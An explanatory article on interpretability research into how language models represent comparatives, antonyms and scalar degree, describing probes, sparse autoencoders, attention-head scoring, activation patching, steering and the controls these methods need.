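# How language models represent comparatives, antonyms and degree or magnitude internally

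## What comparatives, antonyms and degree are, and what a model's internal features are

Speakers use comparatives ("bigger"), antonyms ("hot" and "cold") and words of differing strength ("good", "great", "superb") to say how much of a property something has, and whether it has more than something else. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, can handle all of these. They complete "the opposite of hot is" with "cold", and they usually identify 47 as larger than 38. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have looked for the parts of a model that produce these abilities. Their separate findings raise the broader question of whether a model has one internal code for magnitude, the size of a quantity, that it uses for heights, temperatures, praise and numbers, or a separate mechanism for each.

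### Degrees and scales

A gradable adjective names a property that comes in degrees. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) gives "tall" as the classic example and "prime" as the classic non-gradable adjective, since no number is somewhat prime. Gradable adjectives have comparative and superlative forms ("taller", "tallest") and combine with modifiers such as "slightly" and "extremely". A modifier changes the degree required for a sentence to be true, so Mary must be far taller to count as extremely tall than as somewhat tall.

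The degrees that an adjective refers to form a scale. Kennedy (2001), in *Polar Opposition and the Ontology of ‘Degrees’*, defines a scale as an infinite, linearly ordered set of points together with a dimension, such as height or brightness. "Tall" and "short" therefore share one scale. They differ in polarity, which is the end of the scale that a word points to. Intensity is how far toward that end a word lies, so "good", "great" and "superb" have the same polarity but increasing intensity. "Tiny" and "huge" have opposite polarity but similar intensity. The two properties are easy to confuse because both look like position on a line. Ranking adjectives by strength requires comparing words of the same polarity. *Detecting and ordering adjectival scalemates* (2015) describes an automatic method that does this by discarding antonyms, along with any pair whose polarity differs in a lexicon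 of opinion words.

Whether the plain form of an adjective applies depends on a standard set by context. Kennedy's example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was expensive compared with nails, dog food or a used Volvo, but cheap compared with other interplanetary missions. The comparative needs no such standard, so one person can be taller than another even if neither is tall. The superlative extends the comparison to a whole group, so the tallest person is taller than everyone else in the group.

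Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2019), in *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives*, write this down in a form that a theorem prover can use. Each adjective relates a thing x to a degree d:

- tall(x, d) holds when the height of x is at least d.
- short(x, d) holds when the height of x is at most d.

"A is taller than B" then means that there is some degree d for which tall(A, d) is true and tall(B, d) is false. "B is shorter than A" means that there is some d for which short(B, d) is true and short(A, d) is false. If A is 180 cm tall and B is 170 cm, d = 175 cm satisfies both definitions. A's height is at least 175 cm and B's is not, so A is taller than B. B's height is at most 175 cm and A's is not, so B is shorter than A. For either sentence, such a degree exists exactly when A's height exceeds B's.

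Kennedy derives the same equivalence using stretches of the scale. A's tallness runs from zero to 180 cm and B's from zero to 170 cm, so A's stretch contains B's and extends 10 cm further. A's shortness runs from 180 cm upward without end and B's from 170 cm upward, so B's stretch contains A's and includes the same extra 10 cm.

Kennedy treats degrees as stretches of a scale, rather than as simpler single points, because speakers find "Alice is shorter than Carmen is tall" odd. If Carmen's tallness and her shortness were the same point, the sentence should simply mean that Alice is shorter than Carmen. He explains the oddity by putting positive degrees (from zero up to a point) and negative degrees (from a point upward) in different sets and requiring a comparison to use two degrees from the same set. *The degree functions of negative adjectives* offers an alternative with ordinary numbers,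 in which a negative adjective reverses the values of its positive partner and applies a linear transformation to them. The choice between these accounts has a rough counterpart in a neural network, which might place "tall" and "short" at the two ends of one axis or encode each end separately.

Opposites are also used less symmetrically than the equivalence suggests. "How narrow is the table?" presupposes that the table is narrow, but "How wide is the table?" doesn't presuppose that it is wide. English speakers say "two metres long" but seldom "two metres short". Replacing "tall" with "short" in a test sentence may therefore change the sentence's presuppositions as well as its polarity.

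Numbers fit into the same formalism. Haruta and colleagues' system treats "ten orders" as a collection whose count is at least ten, and "more orders than" as an ordinary comparative over counts. The system can derive that a firm won at least eleven orders from the premises that it won more than another firm and that the other firm won ten. They tested the system on FraCaS, a collection of logical inference problems, where it solved all 22 problems about adjectives and 29 of the 31 about comparatives. They supplied the grammatical analyses by hand, so these scores measure only the logic. The result shows that one treatment of degree can cover both adjectives and numerals, though a network trained on text may not have learned it.

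### Kinds of opposite

The equivalence between "taller" and "shorter" belongs to gradable pairs, and many opposites are of other kinds. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, draw on a classification by the linguist D. Alan Cruse:

- Gradable opposites, such as long and short, name degrees of a variable property. Something can be neither long nor short.
- Complementary opposites, such as dead and alive, divide their domain between them and leave no middle. True and false belong here.
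- Directional opposites, such as up and down or north and south, point opposite ways along an axis. "North" names a heading and does not by itself give an amount.

Relational pairs, such as husband and wife, are another class, but the boundaries between classes are unclear. Mohammad and colleagues label hot and cold "disjoint" opposites in their annotation scheme, because the two words leave part of the temperature scale uncovered. Cruse's scheme counts such pairs as a subtype of gradable antonyms, which is more useful here because hot and cold have the comparatives "hotter" and "colder". When Mohammad and colleagues asked crowdworkers to sort opposites, many pairs had properties of more than one class. Gradable pairs also differ in their logic. Kennedy notes that the equivalence fails for "tiny" and "huge", because calling one thing tinier than another implies that the first is tiny.

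On Cruse's account, opposites of every kind share most of their properties and differ saliently along one dimension. A giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, uses a similar definition and asks whether the one differing property appears in the geometry of a model's word vectors.

The kind of opposite tested affects what such a search can establish. A model that turns "hot" into "cold" might move along a temperature scale, but it might equally have stored the pair or apply a general operation for opposites that also turns "true" into "false" and involves no degrees. Test sets often mix the kinds. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 54 pairs that include hot and cold, tall and short, true and false, and north and south. *Do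 Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) treats antonymy as a single relation, alongside synonymy and the two relations between a general term and a specific one. A good score on a mixed list is evidence about opposites, but tying it to degree would require a breakdown by kind.

### How a language model processes a word

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vector is a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model. Common adjectives are usually one token, while rarer words take several, and models tend to assemble the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token. Experimenters often avoid this by choosing single-token words, as the LessWrong post did, but that skews the evidence towards short, frequent words.

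The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers at one layer for one token an activation. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the vector h at a given position:

h′ = h + (output of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + (output of the MLP)

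Some models, the Pythia family among them, compute the two outputs side by side from the same h.

Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. A head's QK circuit determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and its OV circuit determines what it adds to the residual stream from those tokens. In "the opposite of hot is", a head at "is" might attend to "hot" and add a vector that raises the probability of "cold".

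The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The non-linear function lets a neuron stay near zero until its input passes some level, which a linear function cannot do.

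After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because every head and neuron adds to one sum, researchers can examine a single component's contribution, or remove it and see how the prediction changes.

### Concepts as directions

A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to a concept that a person would recognise. Most of the research on degree starts instead from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode features as directions. A feature is a property of the input that can be recovered from the activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts the hypothesis as a sum:

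h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation and each c is the vector of one concept present in the input. Projecting h onto a feature's direction v gives a single number, h · v, which measures how much of that feature h contains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn.

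Degree seems well suited to a linear representation. If a model had a direction v for size, it could represent "A is bigger than B" as h_A · v being greater than h_B · v. If "tiny", "small", "big" and "huge" had projections of −2, −1, 1 and 2 on v, the sign would give polarity and the distance from zero would give intensity. But a model could also keep polarity on one direction and intensity on another, and then "tiny" and "huge" would have the same high value on the intensity direction. Both arrangements are linear, but adding or removing a direction would have different effects in each.

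*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Known counterexamples count against the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several models represent the numbers they add on a spiral, so magnitude is not necessarily represented as a straight line. The weak version is hard to refute because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it.

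Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one location in it, one precisely defined feature and one set of data. Results can vary widely with the data. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark. The location matters too, because the mathematical arguments for linear concepts cover only a model's last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

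They also split each claim into two parts, whether the model has formed a representation and whether it uses it. A model has formed a linear representation of a feature if some linear function of the activation predicts the feature to within a stated error. It uses the representation if changing that part of the activation changes the output accordingly. A probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, can support only the claim about formation. To show use, researchers must intervene, for instance by activation patching, which replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another.

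### What "shared" can mean

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Claims that a model has a shared representation of magnitude are similarly ambiguous, because "shared" can mean at least five things.

In the least demanding sense, a representation of degree is shared across words on one scale. A single height direction would order "short", "tall" and "towering". It could also serve both "taller" and "shorter", since "A is taller than B" is equivalent to "B is shorter than A".

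If a model represented degree the same way across scales, height, temperature and price would use the same direction. English compares different dimensions in two ways. One relies on common units, so a telescope can be longer than it is wide, but "Alice is taller than she is clever" sounds wrong. The other measures each thing against what is normal for its kind. Kennedy points out that, in this sense, the Sears Tower can be as tall as the San Francisco Bay Bridge is long. A code for "well above the norm" could therefore work for every scale without representing any absolute amount.

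A code shared **across notations and units** would be the same for "47" and "forty-seven", and for 1.8 m and 180 cm. Units make this difficult because comparing the numbers alone can give the wrong order. For example, 1.8 m is more than 170 cm, even though 1.8 is less than 170.

If a feature is shared across languages, English "big" and French "grand" would both activate it. That feature could still be specific to size, with a separate bilingual feature for temperature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that directions can drift from one language to another, as they can between layers.

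If a model represented size adjectives and numbers along one direction, "huge" and "nine million" would lie towards the same end of it. Haruta and colleagues treat adjectives and numbers alike in their logic, but a model might represent them separately, using one code for arithmetic and another for description.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Lee and colleagues argue that finding a linear representation of one feature does not justify assuming that the next is also linear, and that features with the same name can differ. For example, one study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A shared representation also need not be the one that produces the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson report that the attention heads that represent "antonym" invariantly are different from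 those that causally drive a model's performance on the task.

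## Methods for finding a feature and for testing whether the model uses it

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a model has a direction for "more", along which "bigger" differs from "big" in the same way that "hotter" differs from "hot". The simplest way to look for one is subtraction. The researcher puts both members of each pair into the same sentence ("This box is big", "This box is bigger") and records the activation h at the adjective's last token in one layer. With n pairs, the difference vector is

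v = (1/n) Σ [h(comparative) − h(plain)]

Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to one pair, such as size or temperature, and keeps what the pairs have in common. But most comparatives also end in "-er", they are usually rarer than the plain forms, and "than" often follows them, so v could encode any of these properties. If the list contains only words like "big", "tall" and "hot", v may also point towards the high end of scales. Adding "small/smaller" and "cold/colder" should cancel that component, since those comparatives point towards the low end.

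To test v, the researcher takes a pair that played no part in building it and computes

s = [h(colder) − h(cold)] · v

If s is positive, "colder" lies on the correct side of "cold". An unrelated direction would give a positive s for about half of the held-out pairs. The researcher can also measure the cosine between v and the held-out difference. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which raises the cosine between unrelated differences, so measuring the baseline on unrelated word pairs is safer than calculating it.

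### Probes, and why 26 numbers always fit

A linear probe learns a direction from labelled activations. The label y might be 1 for a comparative and 0 for a plain form, or it might be the size of a number. A ridge probe, a common choice for quantities, finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (w · h + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. The output is a direction w and a set of predictions. Researchers usually score the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for.

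A perfect R² means nothing when the activations have many more dimensions than there are examples. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained a ridge probe on 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. R² was 1.0 at every layer. To see why, leave out the constant and the penalty. Fitting 26 labels exactly then means solving 26 equations of the form w · h = y, with 4,096 unknown weights. Let H be the matrix whose 26 rows are the activations. As long as no row is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

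w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

because Hw = HHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y = y. Nothing in this depends on what y contains. The same activations would fit the 26 numbers in a shuffled order, or 26 phone numbers, equally well. A ridge penalty pulls the fit slightly away from exact, but a small one leaves R² very close to 1.

Cacioli recognised that the fit could not even show which layer was best, and added a check that could give a negative result. The check used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most, without using any labels. Cacioli required that axis to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm of the number.

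A probe that accurately predicts the degree of held-out words can still give a poor direction for an intervention. Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (m + c, c), where m is the degree and c is something unrelated. The weights (1, −1) recover m exactly because they subtract c. But raising m moves the activation along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) to the activation would also change c. The difference between the average activations of high-m and low-m words points along (1, 0), provided c doesn't vary systematically with m.

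### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests the arrangement of a whole set of items. The researcher computes the distance between the activations of every two items, for example

d(i, j) = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

and correlates the resulting matrix with the distances that a hypothesis predicts. The usual score is Spearman's ρ, which depends only on the order of the distances. Cacioli compared a linear prediction, |a − b|, with a logarithmic one, |log a − log b|. On the linear prediction, 100 and 150 should be much farther apart than 1 and 2. On the logarithmic one they should be closer together (0.41 against 0.69). The prediction can also be a simple yes or no. Opiełka and colleagues entered 1 for two prompts that illustrated the same concept and 0 otherwise, then scored each attention head by how well the similarities among its outputs matched.

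A model might group comparatives together, with "bigger" near "hotter" and far from "big", or it might group words by stem, with "bigger" near "big". Both predictions may be partly right, so the researcher has to score each one and compare the results.

RSA typically fails when different hypotheses predict similar distances. For instance, larger numbers tend to have more digits, so a good match with size may partly reflect length. Significance tests also have to account for dependence between the distances. Cacioli's 26 numbers give 325 distances, and each number is used in 25 of them. The Mantel test handles this by randomly reassigning the items' labels, 10,000 times in Cacioli's case, and recomputing the correlation each time. RSA also produces a score rather than a direction, so an intervention needs a further step. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads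 and added the resulting vector to a model's activations to steer its answers.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods start from a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list f of mostly zero values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

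The function σ keeps the values non-negative and sparse. Each entry of f is a latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

where S penalises the use of many latents at once. Some versions add a further term to revive latents that never activate.

In the running example, the researcher would look for a latent that activates on "bigger", "hotter" and "colder" but not on "big", "hot" or "cold", and would take its decoder column as a candidate for the "more" direction. If the search fails, the reason may be a flaw in the SAE, even if the model has such a direction.

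One reason is that the latents an SAE learns depend on how many it has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Inserting some of a larger SAE's latents into a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Other latents in the larger SAE mostly repeated what the smaller one already contained, and some of these looked like combinations of several latents from the smaller SAE. The paper uses an example with three colours and three shapes to show why a larger SAE might learn combinations. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two would activate for a blue square. A large SAE could use nine, one for each combination, so only one would activate, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

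The same incentive applies to comparatives. A small SAE might have one latent for "more" and another for temperature, both active on "hotter", while a large SAE might have one latent specifically for "hotter". The size of the SAE, rather than the model, could then determine whether a researcher finds a shared code for "more".

A second SAE can sometimes break such latents down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* trained one on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, words beginning with a capital E and a few others. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the experiments on dictionary size cover only two models.

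Larger dictionaries don't help if two features always occur together in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably tell such features apart. If every comparative ended in "-er" and no other word did, an SAE would have no basis for distinguishing the suffix from the meaning. Phrases such as "more expensive" and nouns such as "teacher" provide that basis because each has only one of the two.

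Latents can also fail to activate on relevant text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then counted how often the latent activated on them. They used an SAE with about a million latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for the real examples themselves.

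Most features in this sample did well, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the features they drew, which were either too rare or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider. One known cause of misses is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is on. A latent for comparatives could likewise stay off for "bigger" because "bigger" has its own latent, and this wouldn't mean that the model treats "bigger" differently from other comparatives.

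### Scoring an attention head from its weights

A researcher can also look for "more" without running the model on any text. Let E be the matrix of token vectors, W_OV the OV weights of one attention head, and U the matrix that converts a final vector into token scores. Then

M = E W_OV U

has a row for every token that the head might attend to. The row for "big" lists how strongly the head would raise the score of each token in the vocabulary, and the question is whether "bigger" is near the top.

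Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this into a score for 20 relations, including adjective to comparative. For a list D of word pairs (s, t), a head's score is the share of pairs in which t is among the k highest entries in the row for s:

φ = (1/|D|) × (number of pairs in D with t in the top k of row s)

They used k = 10 for most relations, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if φ reached 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* instead measures the share of words whose opposite ranks first among the 108 words on its list. A random ranking would succeed about 0.9% of the time by that measure, but about 0.02% for the top 10 of 50,000 tokens,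 so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

Eigenvalues give a more compact summary. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors along one of its special directions, and it is negative if the matrix reverses them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) computes the balance

Σλ / Σ|λ|

which runs from −1, if the matrix only reverses, to 1, if it only preserves. It is tempting to read a strongly negative value as a sign that a head produces opposites. But a head can also be negative because it suppresses the tokens it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes such a head in GPT-2 small. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose scores fall most when the head attends to it.

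The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a word, but not whether it does. They also miss effects that pass through later heads. *Copy Suppression* therefore includes a check on ordinary text. In 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Other heads behave less consistently. When Elhelo and Geva compared their scores with what the heads of Llama 3.1 8B wrote, the correlation for "word to last letter" was 0.67 for words in isolation and only 0.36 in context. The method is limited to single tokens and works poorly in early layers, whose outputs don't yet resemble vocabulary items. *Copy Suppression* partly allows for this by passing the token vectors through the first MLP before applying the head's weights.

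### Changing the activations

Activation patching needs a base prompt, whose run the researcher will change, and a source prompt, which supplies the replacement. For the "more" direction, the base could be "The first box is bigger. The second box is big. The larger box is the", which should lead to "first". The source has the two adjectives exchanged and should lead to "second". Copying the whole activation of each adjective would carry over everything about the word, including its spelling. To transfer only the part along v, the researcher scales v to length 1, written v̂, and computes

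h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · v̂] v̂

If the answer changes to "second" for adjectives that were not used to build v, the direction affects the model's judgement of size. Measuring whether "than" becomes more likely after "big" would be easier, but a direction that encodes only the grammatical form would also pass that test. Patching can also fail if it is done at too late a layer, because attention heads may already have copied the information from the adjectives to the end of the prompt by a middle layer.

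Opiełka and colleagues patched whole attention heads. They corrupted prompts by breaking the relation between the examples, so that "house" led to "cold" and "eagle" to "small". They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

effect of head a = P(correct answer | corrupted prompt, a replaced) − P(correct answer | corrupted prompt)

Averaged over many prompts, this is the head's average indirect effect.

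Ablation removes a component instead of replacing it with one from another prompt. To remove a direction with unit vector v̂ from a hidden state h, researchers compute h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂. To remove a head, they set its output to zero or to its average. Either change can leave the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so researchers need to compare any drop in accuracy with a control, such as removing random heads. Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that scored highest on "country to capital" in Pythia 12B. Accuracy on that task fell from 0.97 to 0, but only to 0.95 when they removed the same number of random heads. Removing the high-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. For "word to first letter", removing the high-scoring heads also lowered accuracy on other tasks, from 0.91 to 0.74, so those heads contribute to more than that one task.

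Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to patch. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a small program that the network might implement, with named variables. In the running example, the variable could be "which box has the comparative". Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation R, while the network itself stays fixed, so that the patched network gives the answers that the program would give:

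h′ = R⁻¹[P₀R h_base + P₁R h_source]

Here P₁ keeps a few of the rotated coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. Patching along v̂ is the case with one coordinate and no learning. The score is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (trials in which the patched network and the patched program agree) / (all trials)

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that IIA equals ordinary accuracy when the base and source inputs are the same. If the answer should stay the same in half of the trials, a patch that does nothing scores 50% in an accurate model.

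DAS searches for a patch that works, so it can find one even in a network that does not implement the hypothesised program. Geiger and colleagues ran it on a randomly initialised network that performed at chance. The search could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that a good fit still counts under DAS as sufficient evidence that the network implements the program.

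A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't guarantee that a subspace represents the proposed variable. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with 100% IIA for "the first word entails the second". They then split it into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, an apparent variable for "A is larger than B" might turn out to be separate representations of A's size and B's size.

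Steering needs no source prompt. The researcher adds a multiple of the vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

In the running example, adding αv to "big" should make the model treat that box as the larger one. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text degenerates. A steering vector also carries over other properties of the prompts used to build it. For example, the "antonym" vector that Opiełka and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions mainly made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to print an opening bracket.

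### Controls

A fair test of the "more" direction needs a word-disjoint split, which keeps "big", "bigger" and "biggest" together in either the training or the test set. Otherwise a probe can score well by memorizing each word's label. A claim about several scales needs a stricter split, because training on "hot/hotter" and testing on "cold/colder" would satisfy a word-disjoint split even though both pairs describe temperature. To test whether "more" is the same for every scale, a researcher should build v from size and height, then test it on temperature and price.

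Shuffling the labels measures how much of a score comes from the procedure itself. For v, this means choosing at random which member of each pair counts as the comparative, rebuilding the vector and repeating the test. Held-out accuracy should fall to about 50%. The shuffled version must repeat every selection step in the original, especially the search for the best layer, because the best of 32 layers will often beat chance even when the labels are meaningless.

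In patching and steering, the control is a random direction of equal size, since any large enough change to the activations will change the output. Cacioli used ten random directions for each test, which is a coarse baseline because a direction with no special effect would still beat all ten about once in 11 tries. Random directions can also be too easy to beat, because activations hardly vary along many of them. The difference between the activations for two unrelated words, scaled to the length of v, is harder to beat. Opiełka and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best result for each model. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of vector, but a random control would need the same search for the comparison to be fair.

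Word frequency is the hardest confound to avoid with pairs like "big/bigger". Cacioli addressed it for numbers by repeating the analysis on 26 nouns with probabilities similar to those of the 26 numbers. For comparatives, the researcher could pair common adjectives with rarer ones that differ in frequency by as much as "big" and "bigger" do. If v also separates the common adjectives from the rarer ones, it at least partly encodes how common a word is.

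### Present, sufficient or necessary

A component is sufficient if changing it alone changes the output as predicted, with the rest of the run left in place. It is necessary if the model performs worse without it. The methods support different claims even when every control succeeds:

| Method | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Difference vector or probe, on held-out words | The information is present, and a linear function can read it |
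| RSA | The activations have the predicted arrangement |
| SAE latent | The direction helps to rebuild activations and follows a recognisable property |
| OV score | The head would promote the target word if it attended to the input word |
| Patching, DAS or steering | Changing the component is sufficient to change the output on these prompts |
| Ablation | The component is necessary for normal performance on these prompts |

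A negative result from ablation is weaker evidence than a positive one. Models often have backup components that compensate when researchers remove the usual one, so a head can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. With steering, the positive result is the weaker evidence, because steering strongly along v may change the answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

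The parts of a model where information is easiest to detect may also not be the parts that use it. In the layers where Cacioli found numbers most clearly arranged by size, pushing activations along the magnitude direction had barely more effect than pushing them along random directions. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the attention heads of two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models by patching effect and by RSA score. The two top-five lists had no heads in common in any model, and the top-twenty lists shared at most four. The heads with high RSA scores could still steer a model towards antonyms when the prompt already contained some antonym pairs, but they had little effect when it contained none. It remains unclear whether these heads pass information to the heads that produce the answer or only act as a backup.

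## Where opposites lie in a model's vector space

"Hot" and "cold" have opposite meanings but occur in almost the same sentences, since people use both words to describe weather, food and hands. A network that learns word vectors from surrounding text therefore gives them similar vectors. Mohammad and colleagues discussed this problem in 2013, according to *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and researchers long treated it as a defect to repair. For example, *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) built the contrast between synonyms and antonyms into the training of word vectors. The resulting vectors distinguished synonyms from antonyms with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the part of speech.

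Similar vectors can still keep opposites apart. Suppose that a vector has two entries, one for the topic and one for the polarity, with hot = (3, 1) and cold = (3, −1). Then

cos(hot, cold) = (3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

The words have a high cosine similarity, but the sign of the second entry separates them. If two opposites share a component of length a and differ only in a polarity of +b or −b, their cosine is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). With a = 10 and b = 1, it is 0.98. A larger shared component brings the cosine closer to 1, which makes the difference in polarity harder to detect from the cosine alone.

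*Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) notes that a component common to almost all words dominates individual word vectors. Representing this component as a shared entry of 30 in the example gives hot = (30, 3, 1) and cold = (30, 3, −1), with a cosine of 0.998. The cosine between hot and a word on a different topic, such as tall = (30, −3, 1), rises from −0.8 to 0.98. Subtracting cold from hot removes both the shared entry and the topic, leaving (0, 0, 2). Most research on opposites in vector space therefore uses difference vectors.

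### Recognising a pair of antonyms

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp tested whether a linear probe can recognise antonyms when cosine similarity can't. They drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word happy relates to sad", averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained a probe at each layer to identify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. With five equally common answers, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

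At the best layer, the probe recognised 68% of antonym pairs in Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the four relations, antonymy was the easiest in every model and synonymy the hardest, at 49%, 54% and 74% respectively. Cosine similarity hardly distinguished the relations. In Pythia-70M, a modest difference between synonyms and antonyms in the token vectors disappeared in later layers, and GPT-2 and Llama also gave nearly the same similarity for every relation. The two measures weren't applied to quite the same data, because Diera and Scherp computed the cosines without the sentences they used for the probes.

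The probe's success may depend heavily on the sentences. In the two-entry example, the average of "hot" and "cold" is (3, 0). Two words for heat would average (3, 1), and two words for cold would average (3, −1). The antonym average lies exactly halfway between the two synonym averages, so no linear probe could put it on one side and both of them on the other. A polarity entry in each word's own vector is therefore not enough to explain the result. The model may compare the words as it reads the sentence and add the outcome to its activations. Alternatively, the probe may rely partly on spelling. The filters that Diera and Scherp applied to WordNet would not have excluded pairs like "happy" and "unhappy", and a probe that learned about prefixes would also succeed on new words.

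Diera and Scherp then looked for the signal in the latents of sparse autoencoders. For Llama, they selected the 256 of 32,768 latents that a probe weighted most heavily for antonymy. Adding these latents to the activations for unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Setting them to zero for real antonym pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 62% of cases. Random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect. Both effects were smaller in GPT-2, at 3 and 13 points, and in Pythia-70M, at 16 and 21.

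Diera and Scherp acknowledge that these effects are on the probe, not on the words Llama produces. They also chose the latents for their weight in a probe, so changing them was likely to change its predictions whether or not Llama uses those latents. The results are even weaker evidence about degree, since only 11% of the pairs are adjectives. The rest are nouns (66%) and verbs (23%), most of which don't name a position on a scale.

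A second study of Llama 3.1 8B obtained a very different result by taking the two words from different sentences. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, used nouns from a corpus in which annotators had marked the sense of each word. Their probe has a matrix W for each relation and scores a pair of activations by

z = e₁ᵀ W e₂

This probe can detect opposite polarity, unlike a probe on averages. In the two-entry example, let W weight the product of the two words' topic entries by 1 and the product of their polarity entries by −1. "Hot" and "cold" then score 9 + 1 = 10, while "hot" and a synonym with the same vector score 9 − 1 = 8.

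Cao and colleagues scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of its antonym predictions that are correct with the share of antonym pairs it finds. They then subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors. Llama scored 0.15 for antonymy, compared with 0.16 for fastText, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. Llama scored higher, at 0.21 to 0.27, on the relations between general and specific terms and between parts and wholes.

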